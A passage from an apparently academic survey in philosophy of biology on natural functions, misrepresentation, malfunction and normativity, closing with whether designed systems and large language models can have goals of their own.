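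Van Hateren (2017) extends the objection in *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, arguing that a function of this kind has no effects beyond those of the heart's muscles and valves. He proposes that every organism contains a process that estimates the organism's fitness and makes its behaviour more variable when the estimate is low. This would give organisms a standard that affects what they do now, but he says the process is a conjecture without direct evidence.

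Bich reports a different criticism, that the account may presuppose the purposes it is meant to explain, because natural selection needs organisms that already keep themselves alive and reproduce. A defender can describe the earliest organisms in purely causal terms, as we describe a flame, and say that purposes appeared once selection had acted on them. The criticism succeeds only if self-maintenance is enough for having a purpose.

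### What a signal represents

Teleosemantics uses functions to explain how a state inside an organism can be about something and can be wrong about it. Millikan's version starts from the consumer, the part or system that uses a signal. The signal represents the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the way that explains why selection favoured that consumer. The signal misrepresents when it occurs and that condition does not hold.

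In one of Millikan's examples, a beaver slaps its tail on the water when it senses danger, and other beavers hear the slap and dive. Diving helped their ancestors when a predator was nearby, so the slap represents danger. Nervous beavers may give many more false alarms than true ones, but the slap still does so because the true alarms explain why beavers dive.

The way the consumer uses a signal can determine which state of the signal stands for food, whereas mutual information could not. If a cell keeps swimming when the signal is on, then "on" stands for food ahead, because swimming on helped its ancestors when food was ahead. On this account, a single false alarm is an error however reliable the signal is. The climb towards methyl-aspartate is also an error, even though it does no harm.

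### The frog and the pellet

A frog catches passing insects with its tongue. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described nerve fibres from the frog's eye that respond strongly to small dark objects moving across its view. A small pellet can trigger the same response, and the frog will snap at it and swallow it. It seems natural to say that the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly.

However, when its ancestors snapped successfully, the thing in front of them was a fly, and also food, and also something small, dark and moving. The signal could represent any of these, and the choice affects when the frog is wrong:

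| What the signal represents | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at an edible beetle | Snapping at a poisoned fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Error | Error | Correct |
| Food | Error | Correct | Error |
| A small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's visual state represents flies or small dark moving things. In the frog's habitat these were nearly always the same objects, so frogs that snapped at flies did about as well as frogs that snapped at small dark moving things.

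Millikan's answer is "food", because snapping and swallowing helped the frog's ancestors by getting them nourishment, whatever the colour of what they caught. Neander preferred something close to "small dark moving thing", because the part that produces the signal has the function of responding to things with a certain appearance. She pointed out that neuroscientists explain the frog's vision in these terms. On her view, the frog sees the pellet correctly and is unlucky that it isn't food. It would misrepresent something if damaged cells responded to a large pale object.

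Neander also offered a general rule, which is to describe a function by the most basic step in the chain that achieves it. The frog gets food by catching an insect, and it catches the insect by detecting a small dark moving thing, so the rule favors describing the function as detecting such things.

Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, describes a case that the rule does not settle. Some mice have evolved hearing especially sensitive to one frequency band because the hawks that hunt them are noisy in that band. A mutation then makes the hawks almost silent in it, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. Its hearing has malfunctioned if its function is to detect hawks, but not if its function is to detect predators that are noisy in that band. These two functions differ in generality, and neither is a step by which the mouse performs the other.

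Winning proposes that the organism fixes the level of generality, because it responds to some details and ignores others. In the frog's case, this seems to favour Neander's answer, since the frog's eye responds to the fly and the pellet in the same way.

The dispute is more serious for a theory of meaning than for a theory of natural norms. Whatever the signal represents, the function of snapping is to feed the frog, so the frog fails when it snaps at a pellet, which does not feed it. It remains open whether the frog has also misrepresented the world.

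### Functions acquired within a lifetime

Natural selection is too slow to account for what an individual animal learns. A dog may run to the door at the sound of its owner's car, though none of its ancestors ever heard that car.

Fred Dretske explained such cases by learning, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). One of his examples is a bird that eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and is sick. The bird already had an internal state that occurred when it saw a monarch. After the bad meal, that state makes the bird hold back, and it has this effect because it indicated monarchs. Dretske concluded that the state thereby acquires the function of indicating them. If the bird later avoids a harmless butterfly with similar markings, it has misrepresented it. (One can still ask whether the state represents monarchs or just those markings, as with the frog.)

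Dretske thought instinct was different. A moth that hears a bat takes evasive action because of what happened to earlier moths, whereas the bird avoids monarchs because of its own experience.

Justin Garson generalised the selected-effects account in another way, arguing that selection does not require reproduction, because a process can also select by keeping some things and eliminating others. In a newborn mouse, for example, several nerve fibres connect to the same muscle fibre and compete until only one connection remains. On Garson's account, the function of the surviving connection is whatever it did that led to its survival.

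A similar process happens on a beach, where the sea wears away soft rocks and leaves hard ones, but nobody thinks the hardness has a function. Garson therefore requires the competing items to belong to a population whose members affect each other's chances of lasting or reproducing. This excludes rocks lying on a beach, but it may not exclude stones that grind against each other in a hollow in a riverbed, where the hard ones wear away the soft.

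Harriet Fagerberg objects that Garson's account makes some traits both functional and dysfunctional. In a tumour, for example, cells compete, and those that escape the immune system leave more copies, so escaping would be one of their functions even though the tumour harms the body. A defender can reply that each process of selection sets its own standard, but then we need a further reason to judge the cells by the body's standard rather than the tumour's.

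Nicholas Shea's "task functions", from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), combine several of these ideas. An outcome is a system's task function if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and if something has stabilised it, meaning that past success helps to explain why the system still produces it. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning from feedback, which makes a trained artificial network an obvious candidate for having task functions. An organism's own persistence can also stabilise an outcome. A bird that finds food today is alive to look for it tomorrow, so its success helps to explain why it still searches that way.

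Shea's account therefore includes the organism's own past as well as its ancestors'. Robustness resembles Nagel's plasticity and persistence, but the cooling cup of coffee does not qualify on Shea's account, because reaching room temperature does not explain why coffee cools.

### Regulation as a kind of selection

*Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection* (González de Prado and Saborido, 2023) extends the selected-effects account to what an organism is doing now. It defines selection as differential reinforcement, in which a process promotes some things and inhibits others because of their effects. Natural selection does this through differences in reproduction, but selection does not require reproduction. An examiner who gives an award only to candidates who pass an exam is also selecting, even if there is only one candidate.

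Regulation fits this definition. In chemotaxis, for example, the regulatory proteins let runs towards an attractant continue and tend to interrupt other runs. González de Prado and Saborido conclude that anyone who thinks natural selection creates purposes should think regulation does too. On their account, a behaviour has the purpose of producing an effect if a regulatory mechanism reinforces the behaviour because it tends to produce that effect. The purpose of the bacterium's run is therefore to reach more attractant, and this does not depend on what the bacterium's ancestors did.

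They also answer the example of the beach rocks and the philosopher Mark Bedau's example of clay crystals that "reproduce" at different rates. Neither case has a regulator. The sea wears down the rocks, but it is not a dedicated mechanism that the rocks make and that controls them.

The purposes that come from regulation can conflict with those that come from evolution. González de Prado and Saborido imagine bacteria whose receptors treat a new and useless substance as an attractant. Methyl-aspartate is close to a real example. González de Prado and Saborido accept that a cell swimming towards such a substance succeeds by the standard of its regulators but fails by the standard of what helped its ancestors, because they think different kinds of selection can set different standards. This is consistent, but it means that regulation alone cannot explain why swimming towards the substance seemed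 to be a mistake.

It is harder to explain how a regulator itself can malfunction. Timothy Schroeder noted that a regulator sets a standard for what it regulates, not for its own activity, so it apparently cannot malfunction. González de Prado and Saborido reply that a second regulator may control the first. But in the animal whose brain injury raised its reference temperature, there may be no second regulator to oppose the new setting, in which case the shivering achieves its purpose. Powers faced the same problem at the top of his hierarchy of control loops.

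Bich objects that González de Prado and Saborido treat regulators apart from the organism that contains them. He thinks a control mechanism taken alone can serve a purpose but not have one of its own, as Jonas said of the torpedo.

A household thermostat supports his objection, since it too seems to select among the states of what it controls. González de Prado and Saborido can exclude the thermostat because they require a regulator to be part of a self-maintaining organisation. But if selection creates the purpose, it is unclear why that requirement should matter. If it does matter, some of the purpose must come from self-maintenance.

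### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson held that Swampman could not really recognise them, because it had never met them, and that it could not mean anything by its words.

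On the selected-effects account, Swampman's organs have the same problem. Its heart pumps exactly as Davidson's did, but the heart has no function because Swampman has no ancestors. If the heart stopped, it would not be malfunctioning, which many people find absurd.

Millikan replies that she is offering a theory of what functions are, not an analysis of what people would say about imaginary cases. Similarly, a liquid that merely looked like water would not refute the chemists' theory of water. Neander pointed out that biologists often classify by descent, so an accidental copy of a cow would not be a cow. Artiga thinks the intuitions behind such examples are too unclear to be strong evidence, but takes more seriously the charge that historical functions are idle. Defenders can add that Swampman's heart still has a causal role in Cummins's sense, so a doctor could explain how it keeps Swampman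 alive and what will happen if it stops.

These replies show that one can keep the account despite the example, but only by accepting that the doctor has no malfunction to treat. Shea's account is a compromise. Swampman has no task functions at first but acquires them as it survives and learns, because its heart's earlier beats help to explain why it is still there. This implies that its heart malfunctions if it stops the next day but not if it stops immediately.

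Accounts based on regulation or self-maintenance give Swampman purposes from the start, which seems to count in their favour. But the man the lightning copied could have been blind from birth. On the organisational account, a blind person's eyes are dysfunctional only by comparison with those of other humans. Swampman counts as human for this comparison only if resembling humans is enough. If being human requires descent from humans, the organisational account's judgements of dysfunction also depend on history.

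### Whether the organisational account is itself historical

Artiga and Martínez argue that the organisational account needs history in any case. They begin with traits that benefit only the next generation, such as semen or the calls greylag geese use to stop their young from trying to fly too soon. Supporters of the account say that such traits help maintain a larger system that includes parents and offspring.

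Artiga and Martínez apply this to a donkey's semen. The semen may help produce the next donkey, but it does not help produce itself. It exists because earlier semen produced this donkey. The circle from a trait to the system and back therefore closes only if we count earlier donkeys' contributions, as a history-based account does. The alternative is to treat all the semen in a lineage as one scattered object, which they call outlandish.

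They then extend the argument to hearts. Donkey hearts also help to maintain the lineage, and the lineage produces new hearts. If the lineage fixes the function of semen, they see no principled reason to deny that it fixes the function of hearts too. The organisational account would then make functions as causally idle as its rival does, and would lose one of its main attractions.

Mossio and Saborido (2016), in *Functions, Organization and Etiology*, reply that this is a misunderstanding of closure. They say that closure describes a network of mutual dependence without reference to time, so the relevant system is not the lineage.

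The argument seems strong for semen and weaker for hearts. This morning's heartbeats help to explain why the same heart is still there this evening, so the causal loop is complete within one animal. That is a principled reason to treat hearts differently, and it involves only the heart's own past. But the organisational account then needs separate explanations for hearts and semen, which its supporters had hoped to avoid. Abstracting from time does not obviously help, because any particular sample of semen still exists because of other samples.

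### Error as a conflict between habits

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to explain error without evolutionary history. They begin with habits, which maintain themselves in a simple way because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce the habit. Habits also depend on each other, and Barandiaran and Rama compare an animal's whole network of habits to a body whose parts keep each other going.

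They picture a goal as a state that attracts behaviour towards it, like a valley into which a ball rolls. But they recognise that this is not enough. If every state that an animal ended up in were a goal, it could never fail, and its ultimate goal would be death. They therefore add three requirements:

- **At the start,** the goal must shape the behaviour. Someone who happens to find a banknote while out walking was not walking in order to find it.
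- **During the behaviour,** the animal must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method.
- **At the end,** the result must make a difference. After success the animal moves on to something else, and after failure it adjusts, tries another way or gives up the goal. A faulty washing machine that endlessly repeats its cycle does none of these.

On this view, an error is a failure of coordination between habits, or between a means and its end. The main example is the A-not-B task, which the psychologist Jean Piaget made famous. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it. After at least three rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant searches at A again.

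Barandiaran and Rama follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who think the same processes produce the correct searches and the mistaken one. Repeated movements towards A leave a motor memory that draws the infant back there, while short-term memory of the hiding draws it towards B. Several findings fit this explanation. Infants make the error more often after more rounds at A. They do better if they stand instead of sit for the search at B, and they do not reliably make the error when the task only involves looking.

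In another experiment, the researcher moved infants to the opposite side of the table after the rounds at A. The movement they had practised now led to B, where they found the toy. The same movement can thus be a success or an error, depending on whether it serves the infant's goal. The search at A succeeds as a habit, which only requires repetition, but fails as a way of getting the toy. Infants also look more at the people around them just after a wrong search, which suggests that they expected to find something.

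The example shows how an animal's own activity can reveal a failure that evolution need not explain. But a conflict does not determine which side is at fault. We count the movement towards A as the error because we rank getting the toy above repeating the habit. Barandiaran and Rama rank maintaining the whole web of habits highest, yet a compulsive gambler's habits may support each other very well while they ruin him.

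Not every error causes a conflict, either. A frog that has swallowed a pellet may go back to waiting, just as it does after swallowing a fly. If the difference never affects its later behaviour, it is hard to see what Barandiaran and Rama could call an error, whereas Millikan can say the frog was wrong as soon as it snapped.

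## Whether biological failure is failure in a normative sense

Streptomycin kills the bacteria that cause tuberculosis by disrupting their ribosomes, which they need to make proteins. On the organisational account, the ribosomes are failing by the bacterium's own standard. On the selected-effects account, they are failing because they no longer do what earlier ribosomes did to keep earlier bacteria alive. The doctor who prescribed the drug can accept every fact these accounts mention and still ask what the word "failing" adds to "the ribosomes have stopped and the cell will die".

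The doctor objects that the argument lacks a premise. Suppose the bacterium will go on existing only if its ribosomes work. It does not follow that the bacterium ought to go on existing, or that its death is bad. To conclude that the ribosomes ought to work, we must add that the bacterium ought to live, which the doctor denies.

### Corti's analysis

The most detailed version of this objection is in Corti's *Organizational normativity and teleology* (2023). Supporters of the organisational account often say that a system must behave in a certain way because "otherwise it would cease to exist". Corti asks how this could show what a part ought to do. He begins with a case in which one thing simply depends on another:

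1. Rain exists only if the sun warms bodies of water.
2. So if the sun did not warm them, there would be no rain.
3. So the function of the sun, or what it ought to do, is to warm bodies of water.

The second step follows from the first, but the third is absurd, even though the sun counts as a constraint on the water cycle.

A supporter will reply that the parts of a cell help to make each other, whereas rain does not help to make the sun. Corti therefore considers two constraints that depend on each other, so that both would disappear if either stopped. He accepts that this mutual dependence makes organisms special, but only in how their causes are arranged. Each constraint depends on the other causally, as rain depends on the sun, and combining the two dependences does not produce an "ought".

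Redefining "existence" does not help. If it means being produced or being maintained, the conditions are still causal. Some supporters say that closure describes relations and leaves out time, so "existence" might mean being conceivable as part of a closed system. But then the claim is true by definition, just as nobody can be a wife without a spouse, and is not specific to organisms. Saying that closure explains why a part is there does not help either, because that explanation is purely causal. Corti thinks the selected-effects account has the same difficulty, since selection is also a causal process.

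He suggests that the argument seems convincing because people tend to value the existence of living things, and because verbs such as "act" and "do" suggest an agent with intentions. Either reason could supply the missing premise, but a supporter of the argument would have to defend that premise separately.

Corti's argument shows that norms can't be deduced from closure. It also explains why counterexamples keep appearing. For example, Justin Garson objected that the parts of a panic attack can sustain each other in a closed way, yet nobody thinks they ought to keep the attack going.

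The argument does not show that closed systems have no norms. Water is H₂O, even though nobody could deduce this from the meaning of the word "water". Similarly, a supporter could propose that being subject to a norm just is having a certain place in a closed system, and defend the proposal by pointing to what it explains. Corti mentions such a strategy, which he calls stipulative and compares to Millikan's theoretical definitions, though he asks how objective a stipulated norm would be. He also sets regulation aside, so his argument does not directly address accounts that rely on it.

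### Whether a broken part still has its function

In *Norms of Nature* (2001), Paul Davies argued that the selected-effects account fails the malfunction test, where it had seemed strongest. He reasoned that a part that cannot do its job no longer belongs to the type that has the job, so it cannot count as malfunctioning.

Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Malfunction Defended*, sets out the argument with the example of the peppered moth. In the nineteenth century, soot darkened the tree trunks around Manchester. Birds could then easily see light-winged moths, and dark-winged moths took over. Davies distinguishes the generic trait, wing colouring of any kind, from the variety that selection favoured, dark wings. This leads to a dilemma:

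- If the function belongs to the generic trait, light wings also have the function of hiding moths on dark bark. But light wings are a rival variety that lost, not broken dark wings.
- If the function belongs only to the favoured variety, a wing has to be dark to have it. By the same reasoning, a heart has to be able to pump to have the function of pumping, so a heart that cannot pump is not malfunctioning.

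The second option would leave the account no better off than Cummins's.

Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument shows at most that a heart must start out able to pump. Such a heart can still belong to the type after an infection damages it, so the argument applies only to defects present from birth. Maarten Franssen's simpler answer is that selection requires only that hearts helped on average, so the ancestral hearts that explain why we have hearts can include some that failed.

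For defects present from birth, Sullivan-Bissett proposes a type broader than the favoured variety but narrower than the generic trait. A part belongs to this type if its structure falls within a certain range and it descends from parts within that range that selection favoured for doing the job. Some structures in the range may be unable to do the job. In Holt-Oram syndrome, for example, a mutation in the gene TBX5 often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The result is close enough to a normal heart to count as a malfunctioning heart, whereas a shapeless lump of tissue would not be a heart.

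She admits that the range is vague in the abstract. A critic may suspect that "close to a normal heart" already contains a standard, but anatomists can judge closeness by structure and development without saying what hearts are for. These replies seem to answer Davies's argument about types.

They do not answer Davies's other argument. According to Brandon's review of the book, also called *Norms of Nature* (2001), Davies asks what "supposed to pump" could mean if the only facts are that earlier hearts pumped and selection favoured them for it. People can expect a heart to pump, but a history of selection includes no such expectation. This is the doctor's objection again, applied to ancestors' success instead of present survival.

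### Standards relative to an end

One reply is that natural norms are weaker than the objection assumes and do not imply that ribosomes have duties. "If the bacterium is to live, its ribosomes must work" is conditional in the same way as "if you want to catch the nine o'clock train, you must leave by half past eight", which places no demand on someone who is staying at home. The doctor can accept the statement about the ribosomes and still prescribe streptomycin.

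Corti's argument does not count against this kind of norm, because the norm is always conditional on an end. But such norms are easy to find. If there is to be rain, the sun must warm the sea, and if the patient is to recover, the bacterium's ribosomes must stop working. Both statements are as true as the one about the bacterium's survival. We therefore still need a reason to judge the ribosomes by one end rather than another, as we do with Weber's functions, which are always relative to some goal state.

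The philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot argued that an organism's form of life gives us reason to count some outcomes as failures in a normative sense. Naturalists describe species in sentences such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies". Thompson pointed out that this sentence describes how mayflies live, not what most of them do, since most die too young to breed. An individual mayfly can fall short of that description.

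In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot added that a feature sets a standard only if it plays a part in the life of the species. A slow deer is defective because deer escape predators by running, but a blue tit without a blue patch on its head is not defective if the patch does nothing for blue tits.

This view easily accounts for reproduction. Breeding is part of how salmon live, so their sex organs can have a function without keeping the fish alive. The view also offers a reply to the objection that the standard comes from the people describing the organism. Cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but growth in a child, so we cannot identify the process without knowing what form of life it belongs to. On this view, describing something as living already involves a standard.

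It is hard to say what makes a description of a form of life correct. Some populations of the Mexican tetra, a freshwater fish, have lived in dark caves for so long that they have lost their eyes. Blindness was presumably a defect in the first fish that entered the caves, but it is not one in today's cave fish. We could date the change to when most of the fish were blind, or to when selection stopped favouring sight, but then statistics or selection would determine the standard. If neither does, it is unclear what makes one description of the fish's life correct. Someone who thinks forms of life are basic can accept this, but leaves the standard unexplained.

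### Failing by degrees

Bich used regulation to answer the objection that if self-maintenance sets the standard, an organism cannot fail at anything until it dies. Barandiaran (2025) develops a more exact answer in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*.

Barandiaran first criticises a proposal by Saborido, Moreno and Mossio. They propose that a part malfunctions when a regulator signals for a change that the part cannot make, as when adrenaline speeds up the heart and a stiff coronary artery does not widen enough. Barandiaran objects that this leaves out an artery that carries too little blood even at rest, and a nervous system that fails to trigger the response to danger.

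Barandiaran's alternative starts from the conditions an organism can be in. In the viable region, it can stay alive indefinitely if nothing disturbs it. In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless something changes. For each precarious condition, there is a smallest sustained change that would prevent the organism's death, and he calls the set of these required changes the normative field.

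Suppose that an animal uses 100 units of energy a day, cannot manage on less, and absorbs only 60. Its absorption must rise by at least 40 units a day. Barandiaran distinguishes three ways in which its gut could fall short:

- **Subfunction:** the gut raises absorption by only 20 units, which is the right direction but not enough.
- **Malfunction:** the gut lowers absorption further.
- **Nonfunction:** the gut has no effect on absorption.

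The theory also has to account for failures that the body compensates for. If one kidney fails, the other can do extra work and keep the blood clean, so the body as a whole may seem to lack nothing. Barandiaran replies that the extra work can eventually scar the healthy kidney. The rest of the body depends on having two, so we can call the first kidney dysfunctional even while the second makes up for it.

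This answers the complaint, because we can now describe an animal as failing slightly, failing badly or recovering. But it does not supply the doctor's missing premise. The normative field specifies what has to change for the animal to survive, and we could specify the same for a snowman. At 3 degrees above freezing, it has to cool by 3 degrees. Barandiaran excludes snowmen by requiring a self-maintaining system whose parts depend on each other, but Corti showed that no "ought" follows from such dependence.

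Unlike the snowman, the animal's body can detect a shortage and act to reduce it. Regulation therefore involves both the deviation and the correction that Bauer wanted from a natural counterpart of a norm. If a norm needs nothing more, both animals and thermostats have norms. The correction shows which state the system tends to restore, but not whether that state is the right one. For example, regulation restored the wrong temperature in the animal whose brain injury had raised its reference temperature.

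### Mistakes by parts that work

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) study the errors that living things make, an approach they call biological mistake theory. They use "action" to mean behaviour directed towards something in a system's surroundings. Action in this sense doesn't require a mind, and the system can be part of an organism, such as the blood. They count an action as correct if it is suited to dealing effectively with those surroundings and as mistaken if it isn't. An action can therefore be a mistake because it is unneeded, too late, too weak, too strong or aimed at the wrong target. Failing to act when action is needed is also a mistake.

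Their main example is blood clotting. When something cuts an artery, cell fragments called platelets have to form a clot before the animal loses too much blood. Platelets cannot detect an injury as such. But a cut exposes collagen, a large protein, and receptors on the platelets respond to a short sequence of three amino acids that repeats along it. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker for the injury. In their definition, x is a marker for y, for a given organism, goal and environment, if:

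1. the organism directs its behaviour towards y in a way that serves the goal,
2. x is not the same thing as y,
3. x is either a feature of y or something separate that regularly goes with it, and
4. the organism could use x to achieve the goal.

Other markers signal an organism to stop. Food can take hours to reach the tissues that need it, so an animal that kept eating until those tissues had enough would eat far too much. In mammals, the stretching of the stomach is one of the signals that end a meal.

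Markers make quick action possible because the amino acid sequence stays the same across very different injuries. They can also lead to mistakes, as when a fatty plaque in an artery presents the same sequence where there is no cut, and the platelets may then form a clot that blocks the artery. Mimics exploit markers too. A parasitic chick, for example, can get food from birds of another species by sounding like their young.

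Platelets that form a clot on a plaque may be working perfectly. This seems to support *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function* (Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, 2024), which concludes that a mistake is not just a kind of malfunction. Chemistry alone doesn't separate correct responses from mistaken ones either. A very different sequence might start clotting just as reliably after an injury, while a slightly different one might start it at the wrong time and kill the animal. Monod made a similar point about the signals that control genes.

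The standard comes from what Hill and colleagues call survival goals, such as getting enough food, keeping warm, fighting infection, avoiding predators and reproducing. They do not think every goal is a survival goal, since some animals sacrifice themselves. They say their theory requires only that some goals are survival goals, and that they know of no argument against this claim.

Clotting helps animals survive, but this doesn't explain what makes survival a goal and not just a result. Hill and colleagues leave aside the dispute over whether norms are in some sense "nonnatural", and claim only that scientists can observe mistakes and test hypotheses about them. Their theory therefore describes in useful detail how an organism with survival goals can go wrong, but doesn't explain why survival should be the standard.

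### Norms as a way of sorting effects

Perhaps biology doesn't need a normative standard. Davies thinks talk of norms is a habit that helps people deal with complicated systems. He still accepts that things have functions, but treats these as contributions to what a hierarchically organised system can do. On his view, Uranus does not have the function of disturbing Neptune's orbit, because the solar system lacks the right kind of hierarchy. A heart does contribute to such a system, but he thinks no natural norm requires it to.

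This deflationary position gives up less than one might expect. Calling the clot on the plaque a mistake groups it with the clots that do not stop bleeding, which is useful because those clots need different treatment. A cardiologist can decide what to do because the clot blocks the artery, the patient will die without help, and the patient wants to live. She does not need to add that the clot violates a norm of its own. Bauer gives examples in which a failure seems to explain something, such as a fawn that hid badly and was caught by an eagle. A deflationist can explain the capture by saying that the fawn lay where the eagle could see it.

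Bauer's harder case is representation. Birds fly into windows because they misperceive glass as open space. If "misperceive" is only a manner of speaking, the bird seems not to represent open space at all, because a representation must be capable of being wrong. Bauer allows that biologists might one day replace such explanations, but he denies that the oddness of natural mistakes is enough reason to give the explanations up.

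A deflationist could explain the crash by saying that glass and open space put the bird's brain in the same state, and that this state makes the bird fly on. This kind of explanation is less convincing for human mistakes, since Davies presumably thinks his opponents are literally mistaken. He could trace that kind of error to the rules of human argument without attributing it to birds, but he would then need to explain where those rules get their authority.

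For hearts and ribosomes, the deflationary position is close to the stipulative strategy that Corti describes. On both views, the causal facts are the same, and biologists can pick out the effects that keep an organism alive. The views differ on whether those effects should be called norms.

### What naturalising is meant to achieve

Nahas and Sachs think that disputes of this kind often mix two projects. One is the scientific project of explaining how organisms develop or shape their own evolution. Biologists may need the idea of a goal for this, in a form they can model and test, but it does not matter much if the boundaries are unclear. Samuel Cusimano and Beckett Sterner complain that what counts as a constraint depends partly on the researcher's interests. Nahas and Sachs reply that this is normal in the study of complex systems, and that closure could still be a good model of how the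 body controls its blood sugar.

The other project is philosophical. Scientific naturalists hold that nature contains only what the best scientific theories describe. Liberal naturalists think this leaves out values, norms and meaning, and want a broader idea of nature. If biology showed that organisms really have purposes of their own, scientific naturalists would have a much better reply to this objection.

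Mistake theory could succeed in the scientific project if it helps researchers predict when blood will clot in the wrong place. Corti's objection matters mainly to the philosophical project, where a useful stipulation is not enough. The same is true of Miguel García-Valdecasas's objection that purposes require a beneficiary and that the organisational account does not provide one. Nahas and Sachs point out that he takes this requirement from Aristotle and that an experimental biologist may not need it.

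They also warn against treating a useful model as a picture of reality. The Mercator map makes Greenland look as big as Africa, and the map's usefulness is not evidence that Greenland is that big. Similarly, accurate predictions about clots would not show that a clot can literally be wrong.

This distinction settles some disputes, but it does not answer Corti's criticisms. Mossio and colleagues make a philosophical claim when they identify an organism's norms with its conditions of existence, so they do need to give the doctor a premise that supports it.

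### Bad for a unit and bad for a subject

Veit's distinction between objective and subjective norms matters here too, because something can be bad for a biological unit, such as an organ, or bad for the organism as a subject. He associates subjective norms with the philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein.

A biological function can fail without this being bad for the organism. A vasectomy prevents a man's sperm from doing what sperm are for, but he may be very glad of it. An animal can also suffer when the part that causes the suffering is working properly. When a dog has toothache, for example, the nerve in the tooth may be working exactly as it should.

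The dog's pain is bad for the dog even if it does not shorten its life. For animals that can suffer, suffering may be a better starting point than "otherwise it would cease to exist", which states only a condition for survival. (Whether their suffering gives anyone else a duty is a further question.) But suffering would not provide a standard for tuberculosis bacteria, unless they too can feel, and even the dog's standard would come from what the dog feels and not from how its parts maintain each other.

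## Whether a designed thing can have goals of its own

An engineer can build a delivery robot that finds its way round obstacles and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. The robot meets Nagel's criteria of plasticity and persistence, but many philosophers would say that its goals are not its own. They have three main arguments:

- **The argument from origin:** the robot's goals are derivative, because they come from its designer or user. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, takes this view of thermostats and guided missiles.
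- **The argument from production:** the robot does not make the parts that do its work. A factory made its motors, whereas a cell makes its own enzymes.
- **The argument from stakes:** the robot loses nothing if it stops. Its owner can switch it off for a month and then switch it on again, but nobody can do that to a pigeon. Jonas's point that a torpedo has no needs is of this kind.

Each of these arguments could hold without the others, though people often treat them as one. If biologists designed a bacterium from scratch to break down plastic, its purpose would come from them. But it would make its own enzymes and die if it stopped working, so only the argument from origin would apply to it.

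Only the argument from production applies to a mature human red blood cell. Nobody designed the cell, and it has to keep pumping out sodium or it will eventually swell and burst. But it has no nucleus or ribosomes, so it can't make new proteins when the old ones wear out.

A tardigrade, a tiny animal that often lives in moss, can dry out, stop nearly all its chemistry and revive years later when it gets wet. For the argument from stakes, we need to imagine an animal that could do this in any conditions and for any length of time. It would lose nothing by stopping, even though it had made its own parts and had no designer.

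### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) tried to define agency for both natural and artificial systems. They started from the idea, common to earlier definitions, that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. From this they drew three conditions that they consider necessary and together sufficient for agency.

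An agent must have individuality, meaning that it distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. A cell does this by making its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody groups them together. If an agent needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

An agent must be the source of what it does, a condition called **interactional asymmetry**. It can be the source without supplying the energy, as when a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Measuring whether the agent or its environment influences the other more doesn't always identify the source either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, although only the diver is acting.

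Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions under which they affect each other:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is some part of Q

The equations for S and E have the same form, so neither side controls the other. The equation for p, which holds only for a limited time, breaks this symmetry because in it the system changes some of the conditions. The diver uses her muscles to push off the rock, replacing the conditions of standing with those of falling. Gravity causes nearly all of her motion after that, but the dive is still her action because she made this change, whereas the person who slipped did not.

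Agency requires normativity, which means that an agent must regulate its interactions according to norms it generates itself. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person who has them, but they aren't actions, because the person doesn't regulate them according to any norm of their own.

A norm is not enough without asymmetry. When a mother warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standard, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

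Barandiaran and colleagues then describe the kind of organisation that would meet their conditions for agency. It is a network of mutually dependent processes, much like closure of constraints, in which each process would run down if isolated. The network must also adjust its relations with the environment in ways that help to keep some of these processes going. Living things qualify, but the definition does not restrict agency to them, because the processes need not be chemical. They could be habits or patterns of brain activity.

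The definition also allows some outside influence. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency, but they accept that a person's social norms come partly from other people. These norms can count as hers because she adopts them and because her success or failure has some effect on her, so the origin of a norm matters less than what she has at stake.

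They admit that the account of asymmetry is unfinished. The person building the model often chooses whether to treat something as a condition or as an ordinary variable, so two researchers could disagree about whether the same system meets the requirement.

### Language models and the three conditions

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

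They conclude that language models lack individuality because people build and maintain them. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the underlying hardware, which is unaffected by what it computes.

Barandiaran and Almendros think the models also lack norms of their own. Training adjusts a model to reduce an error that engineers have defined, and the model does not start to disintegrate if its answers are bad. They call its behaviour "purpose-structured", because it learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps its output within limits that people can accept.

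As further evidence, they say that a model can find errors in its earlier answers only when someone asks it to. This evidence is outdated, since models trained to reason step by step often correct themselves in the middle of an answer. But self-correction would not settle whether a model has goals of its own, because a thermostat also corrects itself.

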